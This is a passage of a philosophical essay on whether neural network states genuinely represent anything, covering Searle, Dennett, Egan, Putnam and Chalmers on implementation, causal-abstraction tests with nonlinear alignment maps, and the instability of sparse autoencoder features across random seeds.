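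Suppose a woman says, "The parents near the cars were late." She can become conscious that "parents" is plural, so Searle can count her belief about the word as genuinely meaningful. But her brain may also have a state that carries the noun's number forward to the verb for a fraction of a second, and she may be unable, even in principle, to become conscious of that state. Searle would then have to say that it represents plural only as-if. For the same reason, he would have to say this of a direction in a language model that does the same job. His principle would also deny genuine meaning to much of what neuroscientists call coding, such as the contribution of one cell to a population vector.

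Searle's connection principle separates states that could become conscious from all others, which puts a network's hidden layers in the same group as a large part of the brain. A neuroscientist who believes that deep unconscious states literally represent things therefore can't use the principle to deny that networks have representations.

Dennett raises a further difficulty by imagining that physiologists find one state of a spider's nervous system that tracks the location of a fly in the web and another that tracks the best route to it. For Searle, whether these states have real intentionality depends on whether the spider is conscious, and he said he had no idea whether fleas, crabs or snails were conscious. The physiologists could know every cause and effect in the spider's nervous system and still not know whether to use the word "represents" literally.

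### How a defender of Searle could respond

The simplest response is to accept all this. Marr's theory would still hold as an account of mechanisms, with "represents" as a convenient metaphor. If a philosophical principle makes some scientists' language less literal than they thought, that is no objection to the principle. Krakauer and Ramsey reach a similar view of neural states by a different argument.

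A defender can also point out that deep unconscious processing in the brain helps to produce conscious experience, as activity in the visual area MT contributes to seeing motion. If language models have no experiences, nothing in them plays such a part. This difference is real, but it doesn't help the brain's hidden codes meet Searle's standard, which requires the state itself to be a candidate for consciousness, not just to help cause another state that is.

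How many states count as genuinely meaningful depends on the words "in principle". Searle considers people whose brains contain the pattern that normally goes with wanting water, but who are built so that they never become conscious of the desire. He replies that the pattern is still the kind of thing that causes a conscious desire, so something must be blocking it. This reply allows more states to count as genuine, but it requires a way to decide when two patterns are of the same kind. Another commentator in the 1980 discussion raised a similar problem. To recognise a silicon mind, Searle would need an abstract description of what it has in common with ours, and his emphasis on the brain's biology doesn't provide one.

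The defender's best argument concerns a zombie, a being that looks for water and talks about it but is never conscious. Searle borrows W. V. Quine's idea that all the facts about someone's verbal behaviour are compatible with conflicting interpretations of their words. He says there is no fact about whether the zombie wants water or H₂O, so its state has no aspectual shape and therefore no intentionality. The same would apply to any network that isn't conscious.

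The step from "no fact favours either content" to "there is no content" is doubtful, because a state could have a less specific content that covers what the two descriptions share. Dennett adds that aspectual shape seems to be just the description under which someone is aware of a thing, and that Searle gives no good reason why descriptions can't be unconscious.

### Dennett's intentional stance and real patterns

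Dennett thinks Searle has the order wrong. He sees consciousness as an advanced product of minds, and he doesn't think intentionality depends on it. In work from the 1970s onwards, he described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can use physics, assume the thing will work as designed, or work out what it ought to believe and want and predict that it will act rationally. He called the third the intentional stance. Most people use it against a chess computer, because the computer's next move is far easier to predict from the aim of winning than from its circuits. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way has beliefs in the only sense there is.

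Attributing a desire to the stone doesn't help us predict anything that we couldn't already predict from the law of falling bodies, so this view gives us no reason to call the stone a believer. Dennett made the idea more exact in *Real Patterns* (1991), where he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than an item-by-item list.

Suppose researchers record whether a network chooses a plural verb in 1,000 sentences. A full list takes 1,000 bits. Someone who already has the activation vectors could replace the list with the rule "plural when half the sum exceeds one half" and a list of exceptions. Identifying each exception takes about 10 bits, so if the rule is wrong in 20 cases, the total is roughly 200 bits plus the length of the rule. Because this description is shorter than the full list, the rule describes a real pattern by Dennett's standard.

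The short description doesn't establish whether later layers use the activity, or whether the activity means "plural" or "calls for a plural verb". Dennett would accept this ambiguity in meaning, since he doubts that there is always one correct interpretation. He rejects Searle's demand for a sharp boundary between genuine and as-if meaning, and thinks that enough simple, half-metaphorical intentionality can add up to genuine intentionality.

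### Egan's intentional gloss

Egan's deflationism also ties content to the interests of whoever describes the system. Mace and Roskies describe her account as having two mappings and a gloss. One mapping picks out the vehicles, the real physical structures that do the computing, and the other assigns them to the terms of a mathematical function. The intentional gloss then connects the computation to what the researchers want to explain.

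For the two-unit layer, Egan's theory would include the values of the units, the operation of taking half their sum, the fact that the result is normally 1 for plural words, and its effect on the verb. The gloss "the direction represents plural" helpfully summarises these facts for people interested in grammar, but it adds nothing to the explanation. This resembles Searle's as-if description, except that Egan applies it to human perception and thought too, so she has no privileged class of conscious states to contrast with the gloss.

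In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) reconstructs Egan's argument. Content can help explain a capacity only if it is both essential and naturalistic. It is essential if scientists tell states apart partly by their content and changing the content makes a difference to the system. It is naturalistic if some relation in nature fixes it, regardless of what researchers find useful. Egan thinks content meets neither condition, because scientists tell states apart by the functions those states compute and choose the content that suits their audience. For example, a cell that responds to faces also responds to two dots above a curved line, but researchers describe it as representing faces because that makes their work easier to follow.

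Mace and Roskies object that researchers can't find the vehicles without first assigning contents. Researchers look for activity that varies with a stimulus or action, provisionally treat it as representing that variable, and revise their view of both the vehicle and its content as results come in. They may start with one cell and end with a population. Mace and Roskies suspect that Egan will have to either extend her pragmatism about content to vehicles or become a full realist about content.

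Mace and Roskies' description fits work on artificial networks. Researchers found the rotated dimensions in the same-or-different network by searching for ones that behaved like "the first pair match". But after the search, they can describe those dimensions and their effects without mentioning the content. So the objection shows that researchers need content to do their work, but not that the network has it. Mace and Roskies acknowledge that a purely causal account might eventually be possible, but they think it would be arbitrary to leave content out of the theory when it is so central to building it.

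Heemskerk accepts Egan's two conditions and argues that one study meets them. In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao described faces by 50 numbers, 25 for shape and 25 for appearance, such as skin texture. They found that each face cell in macaques computes something close to a dot product, multiplying the face's numbers by its own set of weights and adding the results. If a face had just two numbers, 2 for shape and 3 for appearance, a cell with the weights (1, 0) would give the shape value, 2, and a cell with the weights (0, 1) would give the appearance value, 3. Both cells compute a dot product, so Heemskerk argues that only content distinguishes them.

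Egan could reply that dot products with different weights are different functions. Heemskerk answers that the weights are arbitrary numbers until we know which features of faces they correspond to. That is true, but Egan's theory already includes the facts about which features a cell's activity varies with. The remaining disagreement is about whether anything in nature makes one of those features the content.

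Heemskerk's criterion for content is what the system itself can detect and decode. For example, a neuron might fire 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, in a brain where no later cell can distinguish rates above 50. An experimenter could tell the colours apart from the neuron's firing, but the brain couldn't, so the difference between them is not part of the neuron's content. This requirement is stricter than correlation. It is easier to test in an artificial network than in a brain, because researchers know what every later unit in the network computes. Chang and Tsao mainly showed what they themselves could decode, and hypothesized that the brain does the same.

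Heemskerk also limits his realism. He concedes that "face" was only a gloss in this study, because the researchers precisely defined shape and appearance but not "face". By that standard, a label such as "plural" would need a precise definition and a test of whether later layers respond to what the label refers to. If those layers don't distinguish "plural" from "calls for a plural verb", he would regard the remaining indeterminacy as harmless.

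### Representations as posits and as models

An experimenter who adds a direction to a network's activity and sees the verb in its output change may feel that this proves the direction is a genuine representation. The philosopher Ian Hacking reasoned similarly about electrons, saying that if you can spray them, they are real. Bence Nanay applied this reasoning to mental representations, and Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini claimed that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate neural representations.

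Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, disagrees. Stimulating neurons in MT shows that they exist and affect behaviour. Calling their activity a representation also requires a theory of what gives a state its content, and nobody observes the content. She confines her argument to organisms, but networks illustrate it well. Researchers can observe and change every number in the two-unit layer, but they still have to infer its content.

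Scientists believe in many things because their best theories require them, and Drayson thinks they should accept or reject neural representations on the same basis. She doesn't conclude that representations are unreal. Evidence from interventions can support the claim that they are real, but only by favoring a theory that uses representations over one that doesn't.

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond recommends that philosophers stop trying to define representation and ask how the idea helps scientists. He thinks it lets them use the structure of one thing as a model of another. For example, the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device with bronze gears, has a part in which a pin slides along a slot. Researchers treat this part as representing variations in the moon's motion, so they know what pattern to look for in the gears. They can likewise use the rules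 of English agreement as a model of how a layer's activity changes between noun and verb.

Misrepresentation is then a departure from the model. Researchers can set an odd case aside as an error, or study it if it reveals something about the mechanism. For instance, BERT's mistake over "waltzes" might be worth studying, while one caused by random noise might not.

Richmond calls this approach methodological nominalism. He argues that it avoids Ramsey's objection to deflationism because it doesn't try to explain what a representation is. He still regards himself as a realist, because a good representational model contains true claims about real causes. But he admits that his account would be hopeless as a definition, since everyone's hippocampus would then represent everyone else's. His approach can justify researchers in *using* the word "represents", but it leaves open whether the network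 has content when nobody is modelling it.

### Content, understanding and consciousness

These arguments often conflate three questions: whether a feature has content, whether the system that contains it understands anything, and whether the system is conscious. The man in the Chinese Room shows that these questions can have different answers. He is conscious and understands English but not Chinese. Cells in his visual cortex may still represent the strokes of a character that means nothing to him. A state can therefore have content even if the system that contains it doesn't understand what the state helps to process.

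Content, understanding and consciousness also require different evidence. Swapping activity along the direction for "plural" and checking whether the verb changes provides evidence about content. Understanding depends on what the whole system can do with what it represents, such as drawing inferences, explaining them and applying them in unfamiliar situations. If Searle is right, even perfect behaviour wouldn't be enough for understanding. Evidence of consciousness is harder to specify, and a successful probe or swap provides none without a theory connecting such results to consciousness.

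Searle's connection principle ties content to consciousness. A reader who rejects it can accept that a layer represents plural number while doubting that the model understands grammar or experiences anything. Even Searle distinguishes consciousness from intentionality, because he thinks a pain is conscious but isn't about anything beyond itself.

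## Whether any network can be read as representing anything

In the Chinese Room argument, Searle took it for granted that a computer really runs its program, and denied only that this gives its symbols meaning. He later decided that he had conceded too much, and in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) he argued that whether something runs a program depends on how an observer describes it. This argument doesn't assume that meaning requires consciousness, so people who reject that assumption still have to answer it.

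This question matters for neural networks because researchers often support claims about what a network represents by matching the network to an algorithm. For instance, they conclude that a layer represents "the first pair match" because the layer's state behaves like that variable in a simple procedure. If any network could be matched to any algorithm by choosing the right description, such a match would not support these claims.

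### A wall that runs a word processor

A computer only needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s, so engineers can build one out of almost anything, including cogs, water pipes or, in one example that Searle cites, gates worked by cats, mice and cheese. A carburettor, by contrast, can't be built out of pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect.

Searle thought the textbook definition of computation covered far too much. The wall behind him contained so many moving molecules, he argued, that some pattern in their movements would have the same formal structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time. By that definition, the wall was running WordStar, and a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that a brain runs.

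Searle didn't describe the pattern, and he accepted that a tighter definition of computation would probably exclude the wall. His main claim was that nothing in physics makes a voltage a 1 or a 0. He wrote that computational states "are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics".

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, illustrate this with an electronic gate whose voltages do not determine which logical function it computes. The gate outputs 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and otherwise 0. If 5 volts means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes "and". If 0 volts means "true", the output is true when either input is, so the same gate computes "or".

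### Putnam's mapping for a three-state machine

Hilary Putnam had argued in more detail in 1988 that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to outside influences, implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each one. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out Putnam's construction for a machine with two states.

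It works equally well for a traffic light that goes from red to green to amber and back to red. To show that a rock implements this light between 12:00 and 12:06, one would proceed as follows:

1. Divide the time into six one-minute intervals. Putnam argues that the rock's complete physical state never repeats, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. The states it passes through in one interval are therefore different from those in every other. Call the six sets of states s₁ to s₆.
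2. Run the traffic light on paper for six steps.
3. Define "red" for the rock as being in s₁ or s₄, "green" as being in s₂ or s₅, and "amber" as being in s₃ or s₆.
4. Check the result. The rock goes through red, green and amber in the right order, twice.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ |
| As a traffic light | red | green | amber | red | green | amber |
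| As a blinking lamp | on | off | on | off | on | off |

If we instead group the odd minutes together and the even minutes together, the same rock can be read as a blinking lamp. Chalmers notes that if running the right program were enough for having a mind, Putnam's result would mean that a rock has a mind.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that going through the right sequence once is not enough. A system that implements the traffic light must go from green to amber whenever it is green, whatever else is happening. If a cloud had passed over the rock at 12:02, the rock might have entered a state outside all six sets. Chalmers doesn't argue that "s₁ or s₄" is not a natural state of a rock, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support that objection.

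The system must also match transitions that don't occur on a particular run. Suppose a technician can start the traffic light in a fourth state, "flashing", which always leads to red. The rock has no state that corresponds to "flashing", so its history matches only one run of the traffic light.

Chalmers then shows that even these requirements are too easy to meet. A clock that reliably moves through numbered readings can meet them if it is attached to a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. When the dial is at 1, the readings 1, 2, 3 and 4 can count as red, green, amber and red. When the dial is at 2, reading 1 can count as "flashing" and the next three as red, green and amber. Every transition of the traffic light then holds reliably, including the one from "flashing". The same method works for any automaton without inputs, so a clock with a dial would implement them all.

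His solution uses what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, in which each state is a list of values, such as "first pair match: yes, second pair match: no". A physical system implements the automaton only if different parts of the system hold the different values and affect one another as the automaton specifies. A clock reading stands for the whole list at once, so nobody could change one value without changing the others.

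Bishop (2002) replied in *Counterfactuals cannot count* by defending the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open system goes through the same sequence of states as some run of a program. That might matter for theories of consciousness, but it is not enough for representation. A recording of the two-unit layer's activity contains the same vectors in the same order as the layer itself, but it fails Harding's use condition because changing a number in the recording doesn't change any verb.

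A theory that excludes rocks and recordings may still allow one system to implement several automata at the same time. The philosopher Shagrir asks whether Chalmers's theory, or any other, can prevent this. A trained network has plenty of reliable causal structure, but that structure might fit several algorithms with different contents.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The theory of causal abstraction makes precise the requirement that a mapping between a network and an algorithm preserve causal relations. It treats both as causal models, which are lists of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. In the algorithm for the same-or-different task, B₁ is whether the first two objects match, B₂ is whether the last two match, and C is whether B₁ and B₂ are equal.

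An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it would have for a different input, as the swaps in the same-or-different network did.

An algorithm A is a causal abstraction of a network N if there are two translations, τ for states and ω for interventions, such that for every permitted intervention i:

τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(A_ω(i))

Here Nᵢ is the network after the intervention, and Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm.

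The strictest version gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of units, much as Chalmers wanted. This is rarely possible in trained networks, so researchers first apply an alignment map, φ, an invertible function that re-describes a layer's activity in new variables. They swap the values of some of these variables between two inputs, then use the inverse, φ⁻¹, to convert the result back into ordinary activity. In the same-or-different network, φ was a rotation, and the interchange-intervention accuracy was the share of swaps that succeeded.

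### What an unrestricted map can do

Nothing in the definition requires φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- One could list the possible inputs one after another, as one can with all finite strings of text.
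- Different inputs always produce different activation vectors, in every layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activation vector that would lead to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task, so its normal outputs already agree with the algorithm's.

The theorem covers interventions that use values that some input or earlier swap would produce. Its conditions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that language models with random weights almost certainly produce different internal states for different inputs, if one ignores rounding.

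The two-unit layer shows how a map can achieve this. Suppose later layers only have to report whether a word is plural, and do so by checking whether half the sum of the units exceeds one half. A perverse algorithm for the same task uses two variables, P and X. P is 1 if the word is past, and X is 1 if the word is plural or past but not both. It reports "plural" if exactly one of P and X is 1.

| Word | Units | P | X | Plural? |
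|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | no |
| are | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | yes |
| was | (1, -1) | 1 | 1 | no |
| were | (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | yes |

An invertible nonlinear function on the plane can map each word's activation vector to its values of P and X. If a researcher copies P from "was" into "is", the new variables are (1, 0). The inverse function maps these to the activation vector (2, 0), and the later layers output "plural", just as the algorithm does when P is 1 and X is 0. Every other swap also matches the algorithm, so the perverse algorithm scores 100 per cent, although nothing in the later layers computes X.

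A linear map couldn't do this, because X is the property that no linear probe can read from this layer.

In larger networks, many swaps produce combinations that no input would produce. The map can send each of these combinations to any activation vector that gives the required output, and the third condition guarantees that there is one. The theorem shows that such a map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples.

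### High scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested which maps they could learn in practice. Their non-linear map was a small neural network built to run backwards as well as forwards. They compared it with linear maps and with swaps of individual units.

On the same-or-different task, they trained a network with three layers of 16 units until it was over 99 per cent accurate. With linear maps, swaps of the two relations worked much worse in the third layer, as in the original experiment. With the non-linear map, they worked almost perfectly in every layer. The original experiment had suggested that the network combines the two relations after the first layer, but that conclusion now depends on assuming that the network must encode them linearly.

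Sutter and colleagues then applied their maps to networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the best of five runs, the most complex map still reached over 80 per cent in the first layer, where guessing would give about 50. One algorithm copies the identity of the first object and computes the rest in one step. No map scored much above 50 per cent for this algorithm, even on the trained network. They attribute this to the maps' limited capacity, since the object's identity does seem to be present in the activity.

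The researchers also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on the indirect-object task, which uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The correct continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for whether the second sentence begins with the first or the second name, and uses it to choose the other person. Only the models with 160 million or more weights learned the task, but the map reached 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size.

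These results go beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task. They show that a flexible map can produce the right answers under swaps even when the network can't do the task. The random model's activity still differs between sentences, so the map can compute which name is required and find activity that makes the later layers produce it. A high score on swaps is therefore weak evidence about the network unless researchers limit what the map can do. The results don't show that a random network implements the algorithm, because the definition also requires the network and the algorithm to agree when nobody intervenes, and a random model doesn't normally answer "Juana".

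Training did reduce how complex the map had to be. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect before and throughout training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.

Sutter and colleagues say they share the intuition that training put the relevant variable into a simple, usable format, but they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they too may have learned part of the task themselves. Researchers had the same problem with powerful probes.

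### A circuit that never makes the second comparison

Geiger, Harding and Icard offer a circuit as an alternative to the usual same-or-different algorithm. The circuit is small enough to show every step of a translation. Its four inputs, each 0 or 1, form two pairs. The usual algorithm outputs 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

The alternative circuit has only two inner variables. D₁ is 1 if the first pair match. The circuit computes D₂ directly from all four inputs, and D₂ is the final answer, which the output copies. The circuit has no variable for whether the second pair match, and it never uses D₁.

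But one can recover the missing comparison by checking whether D₁ and D₂ are equal:

| First pair | Second pair | D₁ | D₂ (the answer) | Are D₁ and D₂ equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| match | differ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| differ | match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| differ | differ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is 1 exactly when the second pair matches, so it can serve as B₂, and D₁ serves as B₁. This re-description is invertible, so it loses no information.

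Interventions are less straightforward. In the third row, only the second pair match and the answer is 0. In the usual algorithm, setting B₁ to 1 makes B₁ and B₂ equal, so the answer becomes 1. In the alternative circuit, setting D₁ to 1 leaves the answer at 0, because the output depends only on D₂. This change also makes D₁ and D₂ unequal, which would mean the second pair no longer match.

To imitate the algorithm, a researcher has to set D₁ to 1 and replace the rule for D₂ so that D₂ is 1 whenever the second pair match. D₂ and the answer then become 1, and the recovered value of B₂ correctly stays 1. To set B₁ to 0 instead, the researcher would have to make D₂ equal 1 whenever the second pair differ.

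The translation gives the right result in every case, but the researcher achieves this by building a separate comparison of the second pair into the circuit, which is a good reason to doubt that the original circuit used one. Geiger, Harding and Icard still accept that the circuit implements the usual algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation gives complete control over the circuit in the algorithm's terms. They deny that every true claim of this minimal kind is a good explanation.

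### Limiting the map

Allowing only linear maps would exclude the perverse algorithm for the two-unit layer, and the way networks compute gives a reason for this limit. Later units begin by computing weighted sums, so adding (1, 1) to the layer changes their inputs by the same amount whichever word the network is processing. No single vector can be added for both "is" and "are" to raise P and leave X unchanged. A researcher would have to add (2, 0) to the vector for "is" but (0, -2) to the vector for "are".

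Researchers have also used linear maps to locate variables in many tasks, including arithmetic, factual recall and sentiment judgements. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a large pretrained language model carries a causal variable non-linearly. But researchers have mostly used linear tools, so they might have missed such cases.

Smaller networks provide counterexamples. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the networks stored a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a length along that direction. For instance, a symbol might add a length of 1 if it came first and 0.1 if it came second. A symbol in both positions would then have a length of 1.1, and no rotation could put the two positions on separate axes. A rule that allows only linear maps would miss a variable that these networks depend on.

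Another proposal is to allow only natural vehicles. Chalmers's doubt about natural states applies here too, and Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the proposal needs a notion of naturalness beyond the ability to control a system. A more modest version would judge vehicles by what the network's own operations respond to. In the two-unit layer, later units respond to half the sum, which favours "plural" over X without a general theory of what is natural. In the recurrent networks, the same standard would allow a code based on size, provided that later steps decode it. This version is more flexible than a ban on non-linear maps, but applying it requires knowing the later computation in detail.

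Philosophers including Shagrir, Mark Sprevak and Michael Rescorla have considered a third restriction, under which we would first determine what a system's states represent and then accept only algorithms that fit. If training gave the direction (1, 1) the function of carrying number, an algorithm that treated it as part of some other variable would be wrong. This helps if there is independent evidence of what the states represent. But researchers usually match a network to an algorithm because they don't yet know what its inner states represent, and training on whole answers seldom gives a single direction in one layer a clear function.

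### Predicting what the network will do next

Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer to leave the definition of implementation broad and ask which mappings are useful for explanation. They think that if we cared about only one fixed list of inputs and outputs, all mappings that gave full control would be equally good. But researchers see only a sample of a network's behaviour, they want to know how it will behave after further training, and the tasks that interest them have no exact boundaries.

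They imagine a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If she does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, her internal state represented at most sameness of facial expression. We can therefore use the algorithm to predict how she will do with arrows, which we couldn't do from a list of her answers about faces.

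The experiments on language models suggest that this test can expose an artificial mapping. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, successfully used linear maps to predict models' answers to unfamiliar inputs.

The test has to be demanding, though. Sutter and colleagues measured all their scores on examples not used to train the map, so the maps on random networks did generalise to new sentences of the same kind. In the indirect-object task, new names were enough to make a map fail, but it is hard to say in advance how different the new inputs must be. A genuine mechanism can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. A network might compare objects correctly but fail to recognise an arrow, and we would learn nothing from that failure about how it makes comparisons.

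### Whether this makes representation depend on our interests

Geiger, Harding and Icard tie good explanation to the goals and background knowledge of the people who want it. They write that claims about representation and implementation are intertwined with our explanatory aims. This might seem to concede Searle's point, since the observer decides which of many mappings counts.

Observers choose which behaviour to predict, and perhaps how much accuracy to trade for simplicity, but whether the prediction comes true depends on the network. If swapping "the first pair match" works for new kinds of object while a rival mapping fails, this is because of how the network processes those objects. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a mapping is likely to generalise if its vehicles are native to the way the system works. A realist can treat having native vehicles as the fact that makes one mapping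 better than another.

Two mappings might still predict equally well for everything researchers care about but differ elsewhere. Someone interested in a model's current answers could use either, while someone planning to train it further would have a reason to prefer one. A realist would say that at most one describes what the network represents, whether or not anybody needs to know. A deflationist like Egan would say there is no further fact to discover.

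### Two views of observer-independent structure

Two papers from 2026 disagree about how much of a system's computational structure exists without an observer. Both are about consciousness, but their arguments apply to any claim that a system has a particular inner organisation.

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that labels depend on observers. They repeat Alexander Lerchner's example of a sequence of voltages that can be read as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock-market prices. But changing the label doesn't change what the system does or how it responds to interventions, so they count those responses as a fact about the system itself.

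They place the choice of how to divide a system into variables, and which interventions to consider, between labels and causal structure. They concede that the system doesn't determine this choice, but argue that it differs from labelling because it can be wrong. A division into variables predicts what will happen when someone changes one of them, while calling a voltage "1" or "0" predicts nothing.

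Bishop and Nasuto think that even with these constraints, an observer still has to decide what counts as a state, an input and an output, so a computational description can fit a mechanism very closely without being a property of it. They add that evolution doesn't determine which description is correct. It may select a mechanism for what it does, but the same mechanism in the same role supports incompatible computational descriptions, as the gate does. They grant that the number of consistent descriptions falls as a system becomes more complex.

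When it comes to representation, the logic gate only weakly supports their view. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout turns "and" into "or" but doesn't change any prediction about the voltages. Similarly, it makes no difference whether researchers say that a layer's value is high for plural words or low for singular ones. Ma and Kanai can treat both cases as relabeling.

Alignment maps are a more serious challenge to Ma and Kanai, because a nonlinear map changes the division into variables. Ma and Kanai expect a bad division to make false predictions about interventions. But for the interventions that the theorem covers, the perverse algorithm's predictions are all correct. Showing what is wrong with it takes other evidence, such as tests on inputs that the map wasn't fitted to, or the weights that later units apply to the layer.

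Researchers can obtain both kinds of evidence for an artificial network, so they can often show that one division fits the network's workings better than another. Showing this would justify treating half the sum of the two units as a real variable, but not yet calling the variable "plural". For Ma and Kanai, reading a hidden vector as "cat" is an interpretation, and they leave open whether a system's relations to its environment help determine what it computes. A realist about content needs such a relation, or a function acquired in training, to explain why the variable is about plurality rather than the letters "-re".

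## What an inventory of single features leaves out

To match a network to an algorithm, researchers first have to divide the network's activity into variables. For large language models, many do this with a sparse autoencoder, whose dictionary lists directions in a layer's activity, with labels such as "coffee". If the list were complete and the labels correct, it would be an inventory of everything the layer represents.

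### The strong feature hypothesis

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith questions whether such an inventory is possible. The strong feature hypothesis, as he calls it, is that a network's activity is a sum of directions, each with a meaning that people could understand on its own. Smith isn't sure how many researchers would defend this view, but he thinks much of their work depends on it. For example, some have proposed making a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one for danger. That plan fails if the model can do something dangerous that no entry on the list reveals.

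The hypothesis combines three claims:

- The network carries its variables as directions. On the weak version, it does this for some or many of them. On the strong version, it does so for all or nearly all.
- A layer can hold more of these directions than it has units, through superposition.
- Each direction has one meaning, which people can grasp without looking at the rest of the network. Researchers call this monosemanticity.

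A network could satisfy the strong version of the linearity claim without being monosemantic. Smith's example is a counter that goes up by one each time a program repeats a step. A network might store this counter along a single direction, but the counter would correspond to nothing in the input or output, so a label based on the texts that activate it would be useless. Monosemanticity also assumes there are simple meanings to find. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of the breeds, and whether a network should have one feature for dogs, one for greyhounds, or both.

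Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two parts of the linearity claim, that features are stored as directions and that a linear decoder can read them back. If at most k of m possible features are active at once, a layer can store them all with a number of units proportional to k log(m/k). For 10 active features out of a million, k log(m/k) is about 115. But this classical result allows non-linear decoding, so it doesn't guarantee that a later unit could read each feature from a weighted sum.

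Smith thinks the evidence for the weak version of linearity is good, and that version is enough to claim that a single well-tested direction represents plural. The strong hypothesis matters when researchers infer that a direction represents something because it appears in a dictionary, or that a network lacks a representation because the dictionary has no entry for it.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

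An autoencoder starts training with random weights set by a number called the seed. If training discovers features the network already has, different seeds should produce much the same dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a counterpart in another. They counted a pair as shared if the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both between the directions used to detect them and between the directions used to write them back. That threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, but unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

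In a layer of Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent of them. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a given dictionary appeared in no other. Many of the unmatched features had good explanations, so researchers couldn't dismiss them as noise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activity but doesn't list the features the model "truly" uses.

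The mismatch might arise because each dictionary contains a different sample of a very large set of real features, or because the dictionaries describe the same activity with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. Just over half the features were stable, with matches in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, and about a tenth were unstable, with matches in at most 5 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions for writing features back and let several features share a counterpart.

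Removing the stable features from the reconstructed activity damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings in 38.9 per cent of cases for unstable features, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable ones.

Although the unstable directions changed from seed to seed, together they spanned much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a direction they found in the plane reappeared under a different seed only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and the seed influences which set the autoencoder learns. Where this happens in a real network, the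 plane is a better candidate for the vehicle of a representation than any direction in it. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

More training data makes dictionaries more alike, but how well a dictionary reconstructs activity is a poor guide to whether its features are reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for the language model Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder, strict matches rose from 2 per cent after 5 million tokens to 29 per cent after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to its final quality at 5 million. More data does not remove the problem entirely. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of unstable features levelled off at around 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

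Stability doesn't establish that the network uses a feature, either. In the two-unit layer, the extra dictionary entry (2, 0) for "were" could appear with every seed, because training pushes every autoencoder toward short sums. Reproducibility shows that a feature doesn't depend on the seed, but the feature could still depend on assumptions that all the autoencoders share.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

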